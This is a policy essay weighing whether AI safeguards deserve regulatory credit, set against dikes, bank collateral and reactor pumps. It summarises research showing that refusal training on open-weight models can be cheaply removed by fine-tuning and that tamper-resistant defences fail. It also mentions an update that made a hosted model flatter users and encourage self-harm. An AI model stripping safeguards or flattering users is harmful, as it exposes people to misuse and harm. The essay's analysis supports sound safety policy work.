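# Disanalogies between physical-hazard mitigants and software safeguards on AI models

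## AI safeguards and the question of regulatory credit

Companies that build large AI models add safeguards to prevent harmful use. A chatbot may refuse to help with a weapon, a second program may monitor the conversation and cut it off, and the company may close the user's account. Governments have begun to place legal duties on developers of the most powerful models, which they mostly identify by the amount of computation used in training. Safeguards do not affect that measure. Regulators in other fields have long had to decide whether safeguards should count, and the rules for banks, chemical plants and nuclear power stations reduce a firm's burden when it has put solid protection between the hazard and the public.

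A mitigant is a measure that lowers the chance or the size of a loss from a hazard. Regulatory credit is the reduction in a calculated risk, or in the duties that follow from it, that a rule grants because a mitigant is present. A dike, the low wall around a storage tank, is one example. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994), the owner of an American plant that holds a toxic liquid must work out how far dangerous vapour would travel if the fullest vessel emptied at once. The owner has to assume that the liquid spreads into a pool one centimetre deep, unless it is held in by a barrier that works without people, machinery or energy and would still work after withstanding the spill. Ten cubic metres would cover 1,000 square metres of open ground but only 100 square metres inside a dike of that area, which cuts the evaporating surface in the calculation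 to a tenth. If the resulting distance falls short of every home, school and park nearby, the process can qualify for Program 1, the lightest of three sets of duties, provided that it has caused no harm off the site in the past five years and that the owner has coordinated with the local emergency services.

### How training computation sets the class

An AI model's legal burden depends on its designation, the class a rule puts it in. The main example now in force is the European Union's AI Act. Article 51, as consolidated to July 2026 on the European Commission's website, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and it classes models with such capabilities as models "with systemic risk". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that one Nvidia A100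 chip performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, so reaching the threshold would take about 53,000 such chips running for a week. The developer of a model over this threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

A training-compute threshold is a line of this kind. The United States also had one, set at 10²⁶ operations in a 2023 executive order that has since been revoked, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists a looser, non-statutory British counterpart. Regulators like the measure because computation correlates with what a model can do and is easy to add up, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", and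 even their defenders accept that they are imprecise. Heim and Koessler want the threshold to serve as an initial filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny. They write that some models above it may pose little concern, while some below it could be dangerous.

Safeguards added to a finished model do not lower its training-compute figure. Teaching the model to refuse bad requests takes computation, so if that work counts at all, it raises the total. Suppose two firms each use 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train equally capable models. One firm keeps its model on its own servers, screens requests and checks who its customers are. The other posts its model on the internet for anyone to copy. Both models fall in the same class, although someone seeking help with a weapon would probably have a much easier time with the second.

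*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the traditional distinction in risk management between inherent risk, the level before any mitigation, and residual risk, the level after it. A training-compute threshold is a rough proxy for inherent risk. People who ask for regulatory credit for safeguards want the law to account for residual risk as well.

### Hosted and open-weight models

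The two firms in the example differ in how they release their models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides release into seven steps from fully closed to fully open, but the distinction that matters for credit is between two broad kinds of release.

Users can reach a hosted model only through the developer's or a cloud firm's servers, using either a phone app or a programming interface that lets other software send requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on a small amount of new data, without giving them a copy of it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine what the model produces, and then run or change the model themselves.

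The developer of a hosted model can still act after release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists four options: update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor use, or shut the model down. The developer of an open-weight model has none of these options once the weights are released. A site that distributes the files can remove them, which deters casual misusers, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, determined ones can find copies elsewhere, and a developer who publishes a corrected version cannot make anyone adopt it.

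Openness also has benefits. Researchers and small firms that cannot afford to train a leading model can study and adapt an open one, and users can keep sensitive data on their own machines. At the start of 2026, Bengio and colleagues put open models less than a year behind the best closed models on prominent benchmarks. They report proposals to place more legal requirements on open-weight models, such as stricter testing before release, and proposals to exempt them from some duties.

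### The kinds of safeguard

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model's dangerous abilities from being used. (The nuclear industry instead uses the word for inspections that guard against the diversion of material into weapons.) Five kinds of AI safeguard come up repeatedly in the debate over regulatory credit.

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, usually by rewarding good answers and then training it on attempts to get past its refusals. The method has improved, but people still find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

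A classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it labels dangerous. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that they require extra computation and that some attacks defeat them.

Developers monitor accounts for patterns of misuse across a customer's activity so that they can cut the customer off, and they use identity checks to establish who the customer is. Ansari describes proposals that cloud firms vet buyers of large amounts of computation much as banks vet their clients, but notes that nobody has yet worked out how to apply this to ordinary model use, where programs send huge numbers of small requests.

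Protecting the weights against theft involves computer security, staff vetting and the physical security of data centres. This matters because a thief who copies a hosted model's weights has in effect turned it into an open-weight model, and may get it without any safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

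Removing dangerous material, such as virology papers, from the training data is meant to keep the model from acquiring a dangerous ability at all. This is closer to storing less of a hazardous chemical than to building a wall around it. It works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and sorting that much data is expensive and prone to error.

Refusal training and data removal change a model's weights, so their effects carry over to any copy of the weights, at least until someone trains the model further. Classifiers and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they don't protect copies run elsewhere.

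### Two kinds of credit

"Credit" can mean two things for an AI model, and arguments about it often go wrong because the parties have different meanings in mind.

Credit can lower a model's designation by letting a developer who shows that the model is well guarded move it out of a stricter class, or keep it from entering one, and so avoid that class's duties. The dike that helps a process qualify for Program 1 earns this kind of credit. AI law has so far been wary of granting it. The revoked American order covered a model even if its developer supplied it with technical safeguards, according to the *Glossary* of NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. In Europe, a developer may contest the presumption of systemic risk only by pointing to the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge,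 2025).

Safeguards can also count towards meeting the duties that come with a designation, without changing the designation itself. Developers must assess and reduce the risks of a model in the systemic-risk class, and a good classifier is one way to reduce them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers can demonstrate compliance through an approved code of practice or by other adequate means. Many AI companies' voluntary safety policies work similarly. The company tests what the model can do, places it in a tier, applies the safeguards that the tier requires, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Strong safeguards may allow the company to release the model, but they do not change its tier.

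If a safeguard fails on a model that has kept its designation, the developer still owes the regulator evaluations and incident reports, so someone has a fair chance of noticing. Those duties end if the model is taken out of the class because of the safeguard, and the regulator may then learn of the failure from press reports.

### The case for credit and the case against

Supporters of regulatory credit argue that it would give developers more incentive to maintain safeguards. Filters use computing power on every request, strong safeguards can make a model less useful to honest customers, and security staff are expensive. A developer has less reason to maintain safeguards if it carries the same legal burden as a developer without them. Credit would also give developers a motive to produce evidence about how well their safeguards work. Such evidence is scarce, and Bengio and colleagues find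 that developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

Supporters of credit can also argue that it would keep regulation proportionate. A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) finds that the yearly increase is itself growing, which could strain regulators and place excessive duties on a growing number of developers. Raising the threshold would exempt the dangerous new models along with the harmless ones, whereas credit could distinguish between them. Heim and Koessler themselves hold that if the law requires precautions based on computation alone, it should let developers drop them later if they prove unnecessary. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that thresholds, by default, follow the purpose of the regulation. If that purpose is to prevent misuse, a model's exposure to misusers seems a fair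 thing to measure.

Opponents reply that the rule would then depend on something that can fail or disappear. The amount of computation used on a model is fixed, but a developer can strengthen a filter one week and weaken it the next, perhaps because customers complained. Theft of the weights could end the protection within hours. In Ansari's survey of twenty mechanisms for governing models in use, fifteen already have some commercial technology behind them. However, the favourable ratings hold only where the firm running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium skill, and none of the mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five, so they support general caution better than they support any particular score.

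A further objection is that safeguards are hard to assess early enough. Heim and Koessler argue that the first filter must be easy to measure and available early, which they think rules out even evaluations of a model's capabilities. The quality of a safeguard is harder to establish than a capability, and for much of the relevant period the safeguard does not yet exist. They also want the threshold to make risks visible to regulators. Credit that removed the designation would remove some of that visibility, which the regulator would need to judge whether the credit was deserved. This objection is much weaker against credit that counts only towards the duties, since the filter has already been applied by then.

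Supporters of credit can answer that it need not be permanent. A chemical process that stops meeting the conditions of its program must comply with the requirements of the program that now applies, and an AI rule could treat a lapsed safeguard the same way. This seems workable for a hosted model if the regulator learns of the lapse. If the model is open-weight, the regulator could reinstate the duties, but nobody could recall the released weights. Credit on these terms would therefore favour hosting, which some would count as a merit. Others would object that it penalises the form of release that lets poorer researchers and countries take part.

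Physical mitigants receive regulatory credit under four conditions, and how much credit an AI safeguard should get depends on how well it meets them. First, the measure stays in place. Second, the threat does not adapt to it. Spilled solvent, for example, does not change course to find a gap in a containment wall. Third, the measure's failure rate is known from tests or long experience. Fourth, where there are several layers of protection, they fail independently, so a single cause does not disable them all at once.

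## What banking, chemical and nuclear rules require before they give credit

No single rule lists these four conditions together. They appear in the detailed provisions on what a firm may count in a calculation that regulators allow it to make. Banking, chemical and nuclear regulators do not insist on all four equally.

### A dike around a tank

The American rule on chemical accidents begins with a tank that has already burst. According to EPA (1999), the Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on the rule, owners need not consider what caused the worst-case release or how likely it is. They have to work out how fast the spilled liquid would turn into vapour. For a diked liquid at ordinary temperature, the formula is:

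release rate = 1.4 × liquid factor × pool area

The 1.4 accounts for a light wind of 1.5 metres per second, and the liquid factor is a constant for each chemical that reflects how readily it evaporates. The area is in square feet and the result is in pounds per minute. Once the chemical and the weather are fixed, the owner can influence only the area of the pool.

If the largest tank on a site holds 40 cubic metres, a full spill would cover 4,000 square metres at the assumed depth of one centimetre. A dike that encloses 200 square metres cuts the pool area and the estimated release rate roughly twentyfold. The danger distance usually shrinks by a smaller factor. Owners look it up in tables by release rate, release duration, vapour density and whether the surroundings are open or built up.

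The dike slows the release but does not remove any of the chemical. In EPA's example, 20,000 pounds of bromine (about nine tonnes) spills into a dike of 100 square feet and escapes at about 10 pounds a minute for about 33 hours. Without the dike, the pool would cover 3,200 square feet, and the same factors give a release of about 327 pounds a minute for an hour. With the dike, people downwind face a much weaker cloud for much longer, and the plant has time to respond.

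An owner also has to check that the dike can hold the whole spill. In the 40-cubic-metre example, the liquid would stand 20 centimetres deep inside the dike. If the walls are only 15 centimetres high, the dike holds 30 cubic metres and the other 10 run over the top. Under EPA's method, the owner assumes the overflow spreads to a depth of one centimetre, which adds a 1,000-square-metre pool outside the walls and brings the total to 1,200 square metres. The credit then falls from a factor of twenty to about three.

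Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a barrier earns credit only if it is large enough and would survive the spill. EPA applies the same reasoning to buildings. If a toxic gas leaks inside a closed shed, the owner may estimate the release to the outside air at 55 percent of the full rate. This is not allowed if the force of the leak would burst the shed or if workers handle the chemical outdoors, and the owner should use a higher percentage if someone might have left a door or window open.

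In the worst-case calculation, the owner may count only passive mitigation, such as dikes and blast walls. Active mitigation, such as an automatic shut-off valve, needs people, machinery or energy to work. It counts only in a second calculation, the alternative release scenario, which covers a likelier accident such as a split hose. Even there, equipment counts only if it would survive the event that caused the release. Owners of processes in the two stricter programs must do both calculations. Eligibility for the lightest program depends on the worst-case distance, so no shut-off valve can move a process into that program. A valve can reduce the size of the accident the fire service plans for, and EPA considers the alternative scenario the more reasonable basis for that planning.

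A classifier on a developer's server needs electricity and a working computer, so by this definition it is active, as is any AI safeguard that works by running software. A possible argument for still giving credit is that a hosted model without power is harmless, so a safeguard that goes down with the model leaves nobody exposed. This holds for refusal training, which is part of the model. But a classifier can fail while the model keeps answering, unless the developer has built the service to stop whenever the classifier stops.

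The chemical rule is strict overall, but it lets owners take into account one kind of measure that depends on people. These administrative controls are written procedures that limit how much a vessel holds. If a procedure limits a 60 cubic metre tank to 40 cubic metres, the calculation starts from 40. This is a weakness in the rule, because the tank could hold more if somebody ignores the procedure.

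To keep the credit, owners must record the passive mitigation they assumed and the effect they expect from it. They must also review the analysis at least every five years and redo it within six months of any change that might reasonably double or halve the distance.

### Collateral behind a bank loan

Banks must fund part of their lending with their owners' money, known as capital, so that losses fall on the owners before they reach depositors. The required amount depends on the size of each loan, which the rules call the exposure, and on a risk weight for the borrower. Collateral reduces the exposure. The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, in the version due to take effect in November 2028, sets out how. The committee is a body of bank supervisors, and its standards bind banks once national authorities have written them into their own rules. For collateral such as bonds, shares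 and gold, one of its two methods uses this formula:

E* = max{0, E × (1 + He) − C × (1 − Hc − Hfx)}

E* is the exposure that remains after the bank has counted the collateral. E is the current value of what the bank has lent, and C is the current value of the collateral. The three H terms are haircuts, percentages that allow for price movements before the bank can sell. The haircut He increases the exposure when the bank has lent securities, because their price may rise, and is zero for a loan of cash. Hc reduces the value of the collateral, and Hfx reduces it further if the loan and the collateral are in different currencies. The "max" keeps the result from falling below zero when the collateral is worth more than the loan.

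If a bank lends 100 in cash against a bond worth 100 in the same currency, and the bond has a haircut of 4 percent, the bank counts the bond as 96. That leaves an exposure of 4. With a borrower risk weight of 100 percent and a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, the bond reduces the capital required for the loan from 8 to 0.32.

The committee fixes the haircuts, and a bank using this approach cannot substitute its own. They vary with the type of asset, as these cases show, each with a cash loan of 100 and collateral worth 100:

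| Collateral | Haircut | Remaining exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Cash in the same currency, on deposit with the lender | 0% | 0 |
| Top-rated government bond with more than five years to run | 4% | 4 |
| The same bond in a different currency | 4% + 8% | 12 |
| Gold, or shares in a main stock index | 20% | 20 |
| Other shares listed on a recognised exchange | 30% | 30 |
| Shares issued by the borrower | Not eligible | 100 |

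These percentages assume that the bank needs ten business days to close out the deal, and that the two sides revalue the collateral and top it up every day. Ordinary secured loans usually have no top-up clause, so the committee assumes twenty days for them and scales the haircut by the square root of time. The 4 percent haircut becomes 4 × √(20/10), or about 5.7 percent, and the remaining exposure rises to 5.7.

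The last row of the table reflects the rule that the borrower's financial health must not have a "material positive correlation" with the protection. A company's own shares would be worth least when the company stopped paying, which is when the bank would need them. The committee excludes such securities altogether instead of setting a haircut large enough to cover this.

Banking rules also require legal certainty. The bank must have done enough legal work to confirm that the documents bind all parties and are enforceable in every relevant jurisdiction, and it must keep checking. It must also have the right to seize or sell the collateral promptly if the borrower defaults. For example, a bank gets no credit for holding gold as collateral if a court could give the gold to the borrower's other creditors.

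The rules are just as strict about how long protection lasts. A third party's guarantee must be irrevocable, with no clause that lets the guarantor cancel it alone or shorten it later. If protection ends before the loan does, the bank may count only its value multiplied by (t − 0.25)/(T − 0.25), where t and T are the remaining lives of the protection and the loan in years, with T capped at five. Suppose the same bond, worth 96 after its haircut, secures a five-year loan for only the next two years. The bank may count 96 × 1.75/4.75, or about 35, and the exposure rises from 4 to about 65. Protection that ends before the loan gets no credit if it originally ran for less than a year or has under three months left.

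The Basel Committee's rules account for the new risks that credit can create. A bank that relies on collateral takes on legal and operational risks, and the risk that nobody will buy the asset when the bank needs to sell it. If the bank does not control these risks adequately, supervisors may require it to hold more capital.

### A pump in a reactor

Nuclear engineers "take credit" for a piece of equipment when they let a safety analysis assume that it works. The analysis models a hypothetical accident, such as a break in a large cooling pipe, and must show that the fuel stays cool enough. American rules cap the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel at 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). The analysis leaves out equipment that has not qualified for credit, even if it is installed and would very probably run.

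Engineers must also assume the failure of whichever sound item of emergency cooling equipment would do the most damage if lost. The rest must suffice even if the plant has lost its outside electricity supply. For example, a plant might have two emergency pumps, each able to deliver 60 percent of the flow that the fuel needs. Together they could deliver 120 percent, but the analysis may credit only one pump, so the design fails. A third pump of the same size would make the design pass, because two would remain after the assumed failure.

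A pump must be qualified before it can be credited in such an analysis. The manufacturer builds it under a quality programme that keeps records of materials and workmanship. Engineers show by test or calculation that it would survive the earthquake the plant is designed for. If an accident would expose the motor to steam or radiation, a laboratory artificially ages a sample motor and then exposes it to those conditions. Like the dike that must survive the spill, the pump must withstand the conditions in which it is needed, but the evidence is much more elaborate.

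Qualification shows that the pump could work when new. To show that it still can, operators start it at set intervals, commonly every three months, and measure its flow and pressure. If it fails, they must declare it out of service, and they typically have about three days to restore it or begin shutting down the reactor.

That analysis treats a credited pump as either working or not. Probabilistic risk assessment, a second kind of analysis, assigns the pump a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when called on. One plant has too few pump starts to estimate this probability by itself. A plant that tests four pumps every three months records 160 starts in ten years, and it would most likely record no failures in that time whether the pumps fail once in a thousand starts or once in three hundred. A hundred similar plants would record 16,000 starts in the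 same period. At one failure in a thousand, they would have about 16 failures, enough to estimate the rate reasonably well. The industry therefore pools its records, and each plant adjusts the shared estimate using its own experience.

Pooling works because the pumps are similar and mostly fail independently, from causes such as wear. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that the standard methods of hardware safety depend on this. Engineers know what each part is supposed to do, and they have measured how often it fails at random and how long a repair takes. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a flaw causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur, until the design or another relevant factor is changed. Khlaaf concludes that methods built for random failures do not suit AI systems. That seems right, but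 engineers can still measure how often a program fails on a given mix of inputs. The measured rate may be badly wrong for a different mix.

### Independent protection layers

Chemical companies also have to decide how many safety measures are enough. Chemical engineers developed layer of protection analysis in the 1990s because a plant review can easily list a dozen safeguards against one accident, and companies could wrongly assume that a long list was sufficient. The analyst starts with how often something goes wrong and multiplies by the probability of failure on demand of each layer that deserves credit.

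Suppose the level sensor that controls the filling of a tank fails once in ten years, and the tank then overfills. A separate automatic shut-off, with its own sensor, and a dike around the tank each fail one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of a spill beyond the dike is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 100,000 years. The company compares that with the frequency it will tolerate and adds a layer if the figure is too high. The numbers are usually rounded to powers of ten because they aren't known more precisely.

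A safeguard must pass three tests before the analyst may multiply the estimated accident frequency by its probability of failure. It must be effective, meaning big, fast and strong enough to stop the accident by itself. It must be independent of whatever started the accident and of every other safeguard the analyst counts. It must also be auditable, so that someone else can check from records and tests that it performs as claimed. By convention, the analyst gives no credit to a safeguard that fails more than one time in ten.

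Many ordinary safeguards fail these tests. An alarm on the tank fails the independence test if it reads the same sensor whose failure caused the overfilling. An analyst who overlooks this and counts the alarm as stopping nine accidents in ten will estimate one spill in a million years, when the correct figure is one in 100,000. An operator who needs twenty minutes to reach a valve is no protection against a tank that overflows in ten. Training, written procedures, warning signs and routine maintenance usually get no separate credit. They matter a great deal, but much of their effect already shows in the failure rates of the layers they keep in order, so the analyst would be counting it twice. The Basel Committee similarly bans double counting when the borrower's risk weight already reflects the protection.

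These tests are stricter than everyday talk about "layers of defence" suggests. A list of safeguards for a model may well include the developer's terms of service, which forbid misuse. But like a warning sign on a tank, the terms do little to stop someone who intends to misuse the model.

### The argument by analogy

A supporter of credit for AI safeguards can argue from these cases that a mitigant earns regulatory credit if it stays in place, faces a threat that does not adapt to it, has a known failure rate and is independent of the other layers that the firm counts. The supporter then claims that AI safeguards meet these conditions and should therefore earn credit too. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, at least for a regulator who wants to treat like cases alike. But the premise that AI safeguards meet the conditions combines four separate claims, and each can be false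 while the others are true.

The claim about permanence has its clearest counterpart in banking, where a formula reduces the credit for protection that expires before the exposure it covers. A chemical plant owner who alters a dike may have to redo the analysis, and a reactor operator with a broken pump has days to repair it. Supporters of software safeguards can point out that refusal training is built into a model's weights, and that a developer can run a classifier on every request to a hosted model for as long as the model is on sale.

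No calculation in the three fields has a term for a threat that adapts. A cooling pipe does not break because a pump is out for repair, and deliberate attacks on reactors fall under separate security rules. Banking comes closest to an exception, because a borrower in trouble has good reason to pledge the worst asset that the bank will accept. But the list of eligible assets limits that choice, and a borrower who has pledged a government bond cannot make its price fall. Applying the same kind of calculation to AI would mean assuming that dangerous requests arrive at a fairly steady rate, mostly from people without the skill or patience to hunt for gaps. This assumption is easy to omit because the rules for physical hazards never had to state it.

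The third claim, a known failure rate, is best supported by the pump records and layer of protection analysis. A haircut is comparable, since it is an official estimate of how much value an asset could lose before the bank sells it. The worst-case calculation for the dike uses no failure rate. Instead, an engineer calculates the weight of the liquid and the strength of the wall to show that the wall would hold. A supporter of AI credit could try either approach. Developers can attack their own safeguards thousands of times and count how many attacks succeed, which resembles the pump records. But nobody has a general proof that a given classifier will withstand whatever people type into it, which would be the equivalent of the wall calculation.

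Independence, the fourth claim, can mean that protections are independent of each other or of the risk they cover. Layer of protection analysis requires layers that do not share a cause of failure, and reactor engineers allow for shared causes when they multiply the failure rates of similar pumps. The Basel condition on correlation concerns the link between the protection and the borrower whose default it is meant to cover. AI safeguards look independent of each other on a diagram, where refusals happen inside the model, a classifier sits beside it and staff monitor the accounts.

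The argument gives sufficient conditions for credit, so showing that AI safeguards fail one of them does not by itself show that the safeguards deserve none. Existing rules often reduce the credit when there is a shortfall. Collateral that lasts two years of a five-year loan still counts for about a third of its value, and a shut-off valve that gets no credit in the worst-case scenario can still be counted in the alternative scenario. Other shortfalls remove the credit entirely. Collateral in the borrower's own shares and an alarm that reads the broken sensor get none, and both tend to fail when they are needed.

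## Permanence: whether the safeguard stays on the model

A mitigant is permanent enough to earn credit if it is still there when the hazard appears and if removing it would take a lot of effort or draw attention. A dike easily meets this standard. Breaching one would take digging machinery and several hours at the site, where staff would probably notice. The breach would expose only the neighbours of a single tank, since other dikes would be unaffected.

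Refusal training has no such protection once the weights leave the developer's control. A person with a copy can remove it on a rented computer, with nobody watching, and send the modified model to anyone.

### Refusals and abilities share the same parameters

A developer first pretrains a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. Pretraining sets the model's parameters, and whatever the model can do in chemistry or virology is spread across them. Refusal training comes afterwards and is much shorter. It adjusts the same parameters until the model refuses dangerous requests, but it mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, reports the view that such training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities that are still there. The term comes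 from a 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, who found that a little more training on a related task revives the hidden ability.

Since no separate part of the model contains the refusals, more training can reverse the parameter changes that produce them. The person doing it only has to undo the short final stage of the original training, without rebuilding what the model learned in pretraining. Researchers count such training in steps, each a small adjustment to the parameters after the model processes a batch of text.

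Retraining can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) scored models from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly they answered dangerous requests. Hostile retraining brought one of Meta's open models, with 8 billion parameters, to an average of 0.85. Retraining the same model on harmless material, as a firm might do to adapt it to its own business, still brought it to 0.35. Repainting a tank, by contrast, does not lower the wall around it. The firm might not notice the change, because the model would still do the firm's work well.

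### One copy is enough

Suppose a million people download an open-weight model, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of removing its refusals and posting the result. Once one person does, everyone else can use the altered copy without knowing how to make one. If the downloaders act independently, the chance that nobody posts an altered copy is (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 1 in 22,000. A safeguard that made removal ten times less likely would raise that chance only to about 37 percent.

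*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. It also reports that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Sites that distribute models struggle to find and remove the ones that break their rules.

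A developer cannot take back a model once its weights are published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released later that year and could not have withdrawn in the same way. Users were downloading it more than 3 million times a month from one site.

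The Basel rules on protection that expires early offer a way to quantify this. If someone posts an unguarded copy of an open-weight model a month after its release, and the model stays in use for years, refusal training would fall short of the rules' three-month minimum and earn no credit. One argument for still giving credit is that the safeguard keeps working on the unaltered copies, which most people will use, and probably prevents some casual misuse. But the people who most want help with a weapon have the strongest reason to look for the altered copy.

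### What removal costs

Removing refusals costs very little. Casper and colleagues write that even if a model resists thousands of steps of hostile training, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that when OpenAI's own researchers retrained gpt-oss-120b to comply with unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell to nearly 0 percent while its general abilities held up.

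Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine forms of tampering. They searched for the most damaging settings in each case and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on a demanding general exam. Every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 within that limit. In preliminary tests, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, reached 0.88 and 0.93.

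The limit matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. One of the 21 fell from 59 percent on the exam to 18 percent when the researchers maximised harmfulness and ignored everything else. Such a model will agree to any request but may be too damaged to give useful help. The tests show that an attacker who takes some care can remove the safeguard without ruining the model.

Increasing a model's dangerous capabilities costs far more than removing its refusals. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. On most biology tests, the result was still weaker than o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time, and it fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in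 laboratory protocols. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High", the level at which OpenAI's policy requires stronger protection. OpenAI was assessing its own model, and the conclusion applies to a model from 2025.

OpenAI gave refusal training no credit in this test. It assumed that an attacker would remove the safeguard, much as the American chemical rule requires an owner to assume that the largest tank has burst, and measured what the model could still do. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

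### Four ways of holding a model

How long a safeguard lasts depends mostly on who holds the weights.

| Situation | Who can remove refusal training | Do the developer's classifiers still run? | Can the developer reverse the removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone with a copy | No | No |
| Hosted, customers may fine-tune | Customers, partly, through the developer's service | Yes | Yes |
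| Hosted, customers may not fine-tune | The developer | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen weights | The thief and anyone the thief supplies | No | No |

A developer can publish a classifier along with an open-weight model, and honest firms that build on the model may want to use it, but anyone else can leave it off. Casper and colleagues examine ways to release a model only partly, such as keeping some of its layers on the developer's servers, tying it to particular hardware, or distributing it in encrypted form. None is ready for a leading model. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers, and the encryption methods so far work only on models with tens of millions of parameters, which are thousands of times too small. Partial release would also remove much of what makes open models useful. It may still help as a temporary stage before a full release, when a developer can watch how people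 use the model and change its plans.

Customers who fine-tune a hosted model send their data to the developer, which trains the model on its own machines. The developer can screen the data, test the altered model and repair it, and Hossain and colleagues point out that defences which act during or after fine-tuning depend on this kind of central control. Screening is unreliable. Researchers have shown that customers can weaken a model with data that passes the developer's checks, and Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised data as an unsolved problem. Of the four situations, this one is still the closest to a breach in one dike, because the weakened version stays on the developer's servers, tied to one customer's account and behind whatever classifiers the developer runs, and the developer can delete it.

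If customers cannot fine-tune the model, they cannot remove its refusals, though they may still bypass them with jailbreaks. Only the developer can then remove them, deliberately or by mistake. The GPT-4o episode shows how an update can change a model's behaviour for the worse. A classifier that the developer can switch off would fail the Basel condition that a guarantor must not be able to cancel the guarantee alone. It is closer to the written limit on how full a chemical tank may be, which does receive credit. To give credit for such a classifier, a regulator could require notice of every change. The chemical rule allows six months to redo an analysis after a major change, which would be far too long for a filter that an engineer can alter in an afternoon.

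Theft of the weights initially gives fewer people a copy than an open release does, since a government that steals a model may well keep it to itself, though a criminal might post it. The developer may not know about the theft, so it could go on reporting that its safeguards are in place. Whether refusal training stays on a hosted model therefore depends on the security around the weights, which is itself a mitigant.

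### Training meant to resist tampering

Supporters of credit can reply that refusal training is a first attempt and that developers could make safeguards harder to remove, as many researchers have tried to do. Some simulate attacks on a model while training it, so that later hostile training progresses slowly. Others try to disrupt how the model internally processes dangerous topics. No method can stop an attacker with enough data and computing time, so the realistic aim is to increase how much of them an attacker needs.

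Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands hostile training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack the same defences, the best of them hold for only several hundred training steps.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven published defences to three models of about 8 billion parameters each, then attacked the defended models. On the two models trained to follow instructions, four of the defences left average harmfulness after an attack within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others damaged Meta's models so badly that their exam scores fell from 38–46 percent to 7–9 percent, yet the damaged models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness. The seventh reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

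Attack strength explains part of the gap between the original claims and the later tests. When Hossain and colleagues used a much weaker attack and adjusted one defence to suit it, one model's harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every model scored 0.82 or above even with the adjusted defences. A developer could therefore truthfully report an excellent result by testing against a weak attack. A bank cannot do this with collateral, because it does not set its own haircuts.

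The re-tests have limits too. Hossain and colleagues ran most of the defences with the settings their inventors recommended, which may not suit every model, and larger models might behave differently. The field is also small, and Stephen Casper co-wrote both the review and *TamperBench*. However, the review draws on failures found by many separate groups, and overturning them would take a surprising result. On present evidence, a regulator has no good reason to treat tamper-resistant training as more lasting than ordinary refusal training.

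### Leaving the dangerous material out

Leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining text resembles storing less of a hazardous chemical, because both reduce the hazard itself and don't rely on a barrier that someone could breach. If the model never develops the dangerous ability, later training has nothing to uncover.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test so far of filtering pretraining data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on all the text, and others were trained after a filter removed documents on topics close to biological weapons, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents in the strictest version. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computation as training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, and they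 scored close to chance on questions about the removed topics when the questions did not list possible answers.

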